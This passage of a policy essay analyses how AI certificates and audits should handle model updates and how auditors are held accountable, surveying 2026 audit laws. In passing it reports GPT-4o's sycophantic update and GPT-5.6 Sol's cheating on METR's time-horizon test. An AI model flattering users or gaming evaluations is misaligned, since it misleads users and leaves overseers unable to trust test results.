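| Rule | When an assessor would learn of the email tool |
|---|---|
| Three-year term only | At renewal, almost three years later |
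| Three-year term with annual visits | By the following March |
| Review after a material change | Before 20 March, if the developer reports the change |
| Live certification | On 20 March, if the servers report their own settings |

After a downgrade, the certifier could keep the certificate in force for customers who have email switched off and suspend it for the rest. Similarly, under the AI Act, if a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The notified body must give reasons and act proportionately, and the provider must be able to appeal.

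The public notice should also give the date from which the finding no longer holds. If the developer added the email tool on 20 March, the earlier finding still holds for the assistant customers used on 10 March. If the developer hid evidence during the assessment, nobody should rely on the certificate for any date. An employer that used the assistant in early March needs to know which happened.

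Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body keep a public tracker listing each developer's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, and update the entry after a material change. They include automatic downgrades in the methods for AAL-3, but an auditor could already list conditions on a certificate and ask the developer to report when one is no longer met.

### The threshold for a material change

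There is no agreed standard for how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification. Financial auditors have an easier starting point because they can express most errors in money. They might begin with a threshold of about 5% of a company's profit and adjust it for the circumstances. An AI update could make a model slightly better at coding, slightly worse at refusing dangerous requests and much friendlier, and there is no common unit for adding these effects together.

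A scheme that treated every change as material would be easy to enforce with hashes, but correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would suspend the certificate.

It could instead list the types of change that count. CERRE recommends giving examples of changes that count and changes that don't, as European guidance on medical software already does, and would sort changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. Such a list makes decisions more predictable, but the type of a change can be a poor guide to its effect. In Kadadekar's experiments, some models lost most of their refusals after being compressed, a change that sounds like routine engineering.

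A scheme could also rerun the tests and react if the results worsen by more than a set threshold. Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed declines in safety. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of 1,000 independent test prompts. If the developer changes nothing and the evaluator runs a fresh set of 1,000, the two results will typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points by chance. With a threshold of half a point, about one harmless update in five would cause a false alarm. A threshold of two points would almost eliminate false alarms, but the evaluator would miss a real doubling of the failure rate, from 2% to 4%, about half the time.

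Increasing each run to 10,000 prompts would reduce the false alarm rate at the half-point threshold to less than 1%. But more prompts wouldn't reveal a fault that the test doesn't measure, such as sycophancy in a test about cyberattacks.

Small changes can also add up. If the threshold for review is one percentage point and each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.8, ten updates could lower it by eight points without a review. Comparing each new version with the one the assessor examined, rather than with the previous version, would trigger a review at the second update. CERRE suggests periodic reassessment to check whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it notes this would add to companies' compliance work.

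The most practical rule is probably to always review an attestation after some changes, such as removing a safeguard or letting an agent spend money, and to review it after others only if tests show a clear difference from the assessed version. The threshold should be lower for more serious harms, so a small increase in help with biological weapons would matter more than a larger increase in rude answers. Whoever sets the thresholds would have little past evidence to guide them.

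### The costs of frequent review

A rule that requires an auditor to approve changes in advance can delay the ones customers need most. If a fault causes 300 harmful answers a day and the auditor takes two weeks to approve a fix that is ready, customers receive another 4,200 harmful answers. When OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Waiting for approval would have kept the worse version in use for longer.

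A scheme could avoid this by letting developers install urgent safety fixes immediately, report them within a day and have them reviewed afterwards. Developers would be somewhat tempted to call an ordinary release an urgent fix, so the auditor should look for companies that use the exception suspiciously often.

CERRE also worries that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included its paper, and many companies would save money under a lighter rule, though CERRE says the work is independent. The concern is reasonable regardless of who raises it, because a company that faces a new assessment after every improvement may make fewer.

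Frequent reviews can also become superficial. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Repeating it after each of six changes in a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million. If a developer set aside only $600,000, the auditor would have $100,000 for each review and might do little more than rerun the same automated tests. The auditor would do better to spend that money on the parts affected by the change, provided there is also time to check for unexpected effects elsewhere.

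Customers could also receive too many warnings. A company that uses ten certified AI products, each with six material changes a year, would get 60 notices, or more than one a week. If nearly all concern harmless changes, staff will soon stop reading them. Certifiers could put every change in a public log for specialists and contact customers only when a certificate's status changes or the customer needs to do something.

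### Certifying a procedure for making changes

A certifier could avoid many repeat reviews by approving a company's planned product changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the planned changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA first finalised its guidance in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

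The plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the intended modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Consider an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays:

1. The manufacturer says that it will retrain the program every six months on images from new scanners.
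2. It promises to test each version on 2,000 images that it has kept out of training, and to release the version only if it finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs and does not get noticeably worse at any hospital.
3. It considers what could go wrong, such as poorer results for children, and explains how the tests would detect it.

The manufacturer could then release a new version every six months without another application. If it wanted the program to look for lung cancer too, it would need to go back to the FDA, because the plan does not cover that use. The guidance also explains what information the device's labelling must give users and when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

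The AI Act has a narrower version for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider planned at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documents do not count as substantial modifications. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but may avoid several later ones.

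The main drawback is that no outsider may have examined the version customers are using. The regulator or certifier relies on the company to run the tests properly and hold back versions that fail. The breast implant manufacturer PIP also had approved procedures, but it didn't follow them for most of its implants.

Even an honest company following a good plan can cause problems in other programs. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital program estimates each patient's risk from an operation. Its provider updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly people. But a program in the operating theatre uses the risk score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and one on the ward uses it to trigger alarms. Both were set up for the old scores, so the alarm program could become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The plan should at least require the provider to warn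 the suppliers of connected programs before an update.

Change plans work best for a product with a narrow task and known right answers. An expert can check whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, but nobody can list what a general-purpose model should do in every conversation. GPT-4o's sycophantic update went through OpenAI's normal checks, none of which measured sycophancy. A certificate for that release procedure could have remained valid throughout the episode. For general-purpose models, a plan might reasonably cover limited changes, such as a stricter filter or a correction to the system prompt, while new training would still require an outside assessment.

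Random checks could recover some of the lost assurance. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a year under an approved plan, and an auditor re-examines ten at random. If the developer skipped the required tests on ten of the 50, the auditor would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. The auditor should also use some test questions the developer has never seen, since a developer that reuses the same 2,000 images for years may gradually fit its product to them.

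Buyers need to know whether an assessor approved the way a company tests its updates or tested the model itself. Approval of the company's testing process may hold for years, whereas a test of the model may apply to the current version for only a few weeks. While it applies, the model test gives customers much better evidence about the model. If a scheme used the same mark for both, customers would probably assume that an assessor had tested the model they were using.

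## Who holds certifiers and auditors to account

An auditor who agrees to re-examine ten of a developer's 50 changes could skip all ten and sign the report anyway. Customers would see the same mark. Older industries use four controls to discourage this:

| Control | Who acts | Evidence | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body or government authority | The certifier's procedures, sampled files and auditors observed at work | Up to two years between checks |
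| Inspection of finished audits | A regulator | The auditor's working papers | One to three years |
| Liability | Injured people and the courts | Proof of negligence, harm and a link between them | Often ten years or more |
| Loss of licence | A regulator or professional body | Proven misconduct or repeated failures | Several years |

### Accreditation

An accreditation body starts checking a certifier before the certifier has made any mistakes. Its assessors read the certifier's procedures, visit its offices, sample its client files and accompany its auditors to a client's site. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, limits each accreditation to five years and requires further checks during that time. If the assessors find a serious fault, the accreditation body can require the certifier to correct it, or can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

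Certifiers usually pay for their own accreditation, so they have a reason to look for a lenient accreditor. EU law prevents this by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which may not compete with those of other countries. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete. Auditors also know when an assessor is watching them and may work more carefully that day.

In the EU, a government authority checks and designates the notified bodies that certify medical devices. German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland, which certified the breast implant manufacturer PIP. Their supervision did not expose PIP's fraud, and TÜV Rheinland continued to certify medical devices after the fraud came to light. An assessor who read the PIP file could have seen how little TÜV Rheinland had checked, but the rules at the time did not clearly require it to check more.

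The EU tightened those rules afterwards. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, and experts from other EU countries began to join national authorities' assessments of notified bodies. A regulation adopted in April 2017 required unannounced visits at least once every five years.

### Inspecting finished audits

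An inspector who reads the working papers of a finished audit can see what the auditor did for that client. Until 2002, American accounting firms mainly reviewed each other. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 such companies, and it inspects the rest at least every three years.

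PCAOB inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the working papers and question the auditors. In 2024 they found that 39% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the figure was 20%. Because inspectors favour difficult audits, the rate among all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were false.

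Inspection works best against bad habits. Suppose a firm signs 40 audits in a year, ten of them without proper checks, and an inspector opens four files at random. The chance of finding at least one bad audit is:

1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37) ≈ 0.70

If only one of the 40 is bad, the chance falls to 10%. There are so few frontier AI developers that an inspector could read every audit file.

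There is also evidence that auditors do better work when they expect an inspection. Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. In a 2016 study, he found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether those clients would stay in business.

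The inspections give investors limited information. The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm, typically more than a year after the audits, and does not name the companies whose audits were deficient. It also keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. If inspectors of AI auditors reported in the same way, a model might be off the market before they published any criticism of its audit, and its users would not know which model the criticism concerned.

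Auditors can also cheat their inspectors. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People at the firm, some of them hired from the PCAOB, had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the files before the inspections.

A regulator of this kind also needs continued political support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision.

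### Liability to people who relied on the certificate

A certifier's contract is with the firm it certifies, so a stranger who relied on the certificate may have no right to compensation. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), for example, a lender had relied on the audited accounts of a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that the auditor did not owe the lender damages for negligence, because one careless mistake could otherwise expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers. The lender could still sue for fraud.

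Courts have sometimes been more generous to people who suffer physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. A California appeal court held that the seal's owner could be liable if it had endorsed the shoes carelessly, even though it hadn't made or sold them. The owner had invited shoppers to rely on the seal and benefited when they did.

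An injured person must still prove that the certifier was careless and that proper work would have prevented the harm. This takes time, which weakens the threat of liability, and the manager who approved the certificate may have retired before the certifier has to pay. If a certifier faces a 10% chance of owing $100 million in 15 years, the expected payment is $10 million, but at a discount rate of 7% a year it is worth only about $3.6 million today.

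### The PIP litigation

Patients sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP had gone bankrupt and they could recover little from it. PIP's insurance also covered only harm that occurred in France, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2020 that EU law did not forbid this limit.

One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected the factory without notice and examined the records and implants. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what a notified body had to do.

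The EU court ruled on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that the rules were meant to protect patients, though it left it to national law to determine when a careless notified body owed them damages.

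Schmitt lost in Germany that June, because the lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. French courts had meanwhile changed their minds repeatedly:

| Date | French court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland liable; provisional payment of €3,000 to each of nearly 1,700 women |
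| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Decision overturned |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | In a separate case, €60 million in provisional payments to about 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, the highest civil court | 2015 decision quashed; new hearing in Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liability upheld in the separate case |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV Rheinland found negligent at the new hearing |

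TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it did its job properly and that PIP deceived it. The Paris ruling came 11 years after regulators uncovered the fraud and about 20 years after it began. Later proceedings concerned which women qualified for compensation and how much each should receive.

The litigation got money to many patients who would otherwise have received little, but it was a poor way to protect them from faulty implants. A German patient and a French patient with the same implants and certifier could also get opposite results. In an AI case, the evidence might be even harder to assemble, since a court would need the exact model, settings and logs from years earlier. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, which should at least help them pay damages if they lose.

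### Losing the right to certify

A regulator can stop an auditor from practising, but often does so only after the harm has occurred. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner from auditing listed companies. The SEC found that staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The failures affected more than 1,500 company filings, going back to January 2021. PCAOB inspectors had already reported serious deficiencies in the firm's audits, but the firm kept its clients and continued to sign audit reports.

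A sanction can also destroy a firm before its appeals are decided. In June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. The firm gave up auditing listed companies within three months. Little of the firm remained when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Regulators would also find it hard to remove a careless AI auditor, because there are so few that removing one might leave several developers with nobody to assess them. Smaller sanctions would be easier to use, such as barring the auditor from taking new clients for a year or requiring a second auditor on all its engagements.

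### Illinois: compulsory audits without an approved auditor

Illinois has the only American state law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), on 6 July 2026. The audit duty covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the definition, whichever is later.

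Each year, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance. The auditor's report must explain any failures and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

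Much of what the auditor checks comes from the developer's own safety framework, which sets the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous. A developer with lenient thresholds could still get a favourable report, as it could an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Publishing the framework and the audit summary helps, because outsiders can read them together and criticise the thresholds.

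No state body approves the auditor. The law requires auditors to be competent in frontier-model safety and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that they must be free of specified conflicts of interest. The developer initially decides who meets these conditions.

A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish the required documents faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a moderately deep (AAL-2) audit would cost $1 million or more, so a first fine could be cheaper than a thorough audit. However, a company that openly refused an audit would have to explain itself to customers. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It gives injured people no new right to sue (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

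An audit report could still matter in a lawsuit brought on other grounds. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that a report may become evidence in litigation and suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege in their audits. Developers have a legitimate interest in confidential legal advice, but if they route safety discussions through lawyers, auditors may be unable to see the most revealing ones.

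### California: what became of SB 813

The governor signed SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the chaptered text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Only its best-known provision, a legal shield for certified developers, failed, although the essay in AI Frontiers says that the bill itself did.

Legislators removed much of the original bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Originally, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. By January 2026, the bill proposed a new state commission instead. The bill's source was the campaign group Fathom, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses'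 *SB 813* (2026). The final law has neither the presumption nor the commission.

Under the law as passed, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). It must consider their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of such problems as false statements in audit reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

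Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can therefore weigh a favourable audit against other evidence, such as evidence that the developer ignored an employee's warning.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance. The reports do not have to include its findings about any developer, so a reader may not learn from them whether a particular company passed.

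### California's register of auditors

The governor approved a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone must register with the Government Operations Agency before offering or carrying out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

California will require auditors to register, but it will not test their competence. To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, qualifications and procedures. The agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement, yet auditors must display their registration numbers in all their advertising, and buyers could easily mistake an official number for a sign of quality. The designation that is based on competence remains optional.

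AB 1405 does impose useful duties on auditors once they register:

- They may not audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They may not assign someone who worked on the audited subject for the client in the past 12 months.
- Their reports must state what they did not assess and where they lacked access.
- They must keep the evidence for at least ten years.

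An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating with the client as soon as the audit ends.

Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may then investigate. The agency can refer the case to the attorney general, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to respond or correct the problem. Licensed accountants answer to their own state board instead. Neither law sets up routine inspections like the PCAOB's, so the agency will depend on complaints. But an auditor's client has no reason to complain about leniency, and the public may never see the report because it goes to the client. The ten years of records would make routine inspections possible if California later introduced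 them.

The same secrecy could make it hard to sue a careless auditor. The shopper in the Good Housekeeping case had seen the seal, but someone harmed by an AI product would struggle to show that they relied on a private report.

Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators inside the leading developers and set standards for an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that their recommendations were due in November. As of early December 2026, no report from the group is publicly known.

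### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it completely. This design is closer to SB 813's original idea than California's final law is. The limit of five should make supervision easier, but removing one IVO for bad work would cut the pilot's capacity by a fifth.

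Virginia legislators have told a state commission to recommend a licensing system and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. The bill has supporters in both parties, and the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

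On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

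The accord contains no penalty and no promise to publish the auditor's findings. It does say that turning the commitments into law may make sense as the technology develops. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force announced on 4 October will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

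| Rule | Who must be assessed | Who approves the assessor | What the public sees | Penalty or legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Nobody | Summary and redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Designation criteria | IVO can lose its designation; audit is evidence in court |
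| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Nobody; the agency only registers them | Auditors' details and procedures | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Connecticut pilot | No general duty reported | Consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | No details reported | Some help in court |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest frontier developers | A licensing scheme | Reports go to federal overseers | No effect unless enacted |
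| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | Each company | No duty to publish | None |

The first Illinois audits can begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, a year before California has to open its register. Developers will therefore probably choose auditors for their first compulsory audits before any state has published a list of suitable auditors.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

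The accord does not define "independent", name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have agreed to meet and develop standards. Until those standards exist, one company could hire a team of specialists for six months and another could hire a consultant for a week, and both could truthfully say they had kept their promise.

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai says assessors should meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed. She also says a favourable report deserves suspicion if the assessor helped to design the controls or agreed to leave the main risks out of scope.

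Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. Stricter qualifications for auditors would probably bring Schellman more business, especially if they relied on accreditation that established audit firms already have. The text of the accord still supports her criticism. Her remedy needs more care, because a rule based on accountants' qualifications could exclude a research group such as METR, which has more experience testing frontier models than most audit firms. Desai herself says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

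### The risk of licensing too early

Some critics think governments should wait before licensing AI auditors. When California's legislature considered AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but researchers with no such interest share part of her concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable assessment as an open technical problem and says it is still hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know.

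Licensing auditors can make immature methods harder to replace. Suppose that in January 2026 a government had licensed auditors to use METR's time-horizon test and required models to score below some limit. Auditors would have bought the software and trained staff, and developers would have learned what they needed to pass. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made the test unreliable. METR was free to turn to other evidence, but a licensed auditor might have had to keep reporting the official score until the government changed the rule.

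Such delays have occurred in financial auditing. When the PCAOB began work in 2003, it temporarily adopted the accounting profession's existing standards. One of them, written in the early 1990s, covers how auditors ask banks and customers to confirm what a company says it owns or is owed. The PCAOB did not replace it until 2023, by which time most banks had stopped handling such requests by post.

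Legal duties can also make organisations less ambitious. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

Waiting for the science to mature also has drawbacks. Developers are already hiring evaluators and announcing the results, and they will continue even if no one checks the evaluators. Many of the failures described above had little to do with immature science. BF Borgers copied old audit papers, and KPMG's staff used stolen inspection lists. A regulator can forbid this kind of conduct without having a perfect test for dangerous AI.

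Governments can reduce the risk of lock-in by licensing auditors for their competence, independence and record-keeping, while leaving the choice of tests open. SB 813 partly does this. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must regularly revise its criteria as the technology changes. The agency could also set an expiry date for each approved method. Auditors would then have to show that an old method still worked on current models to keep using it.
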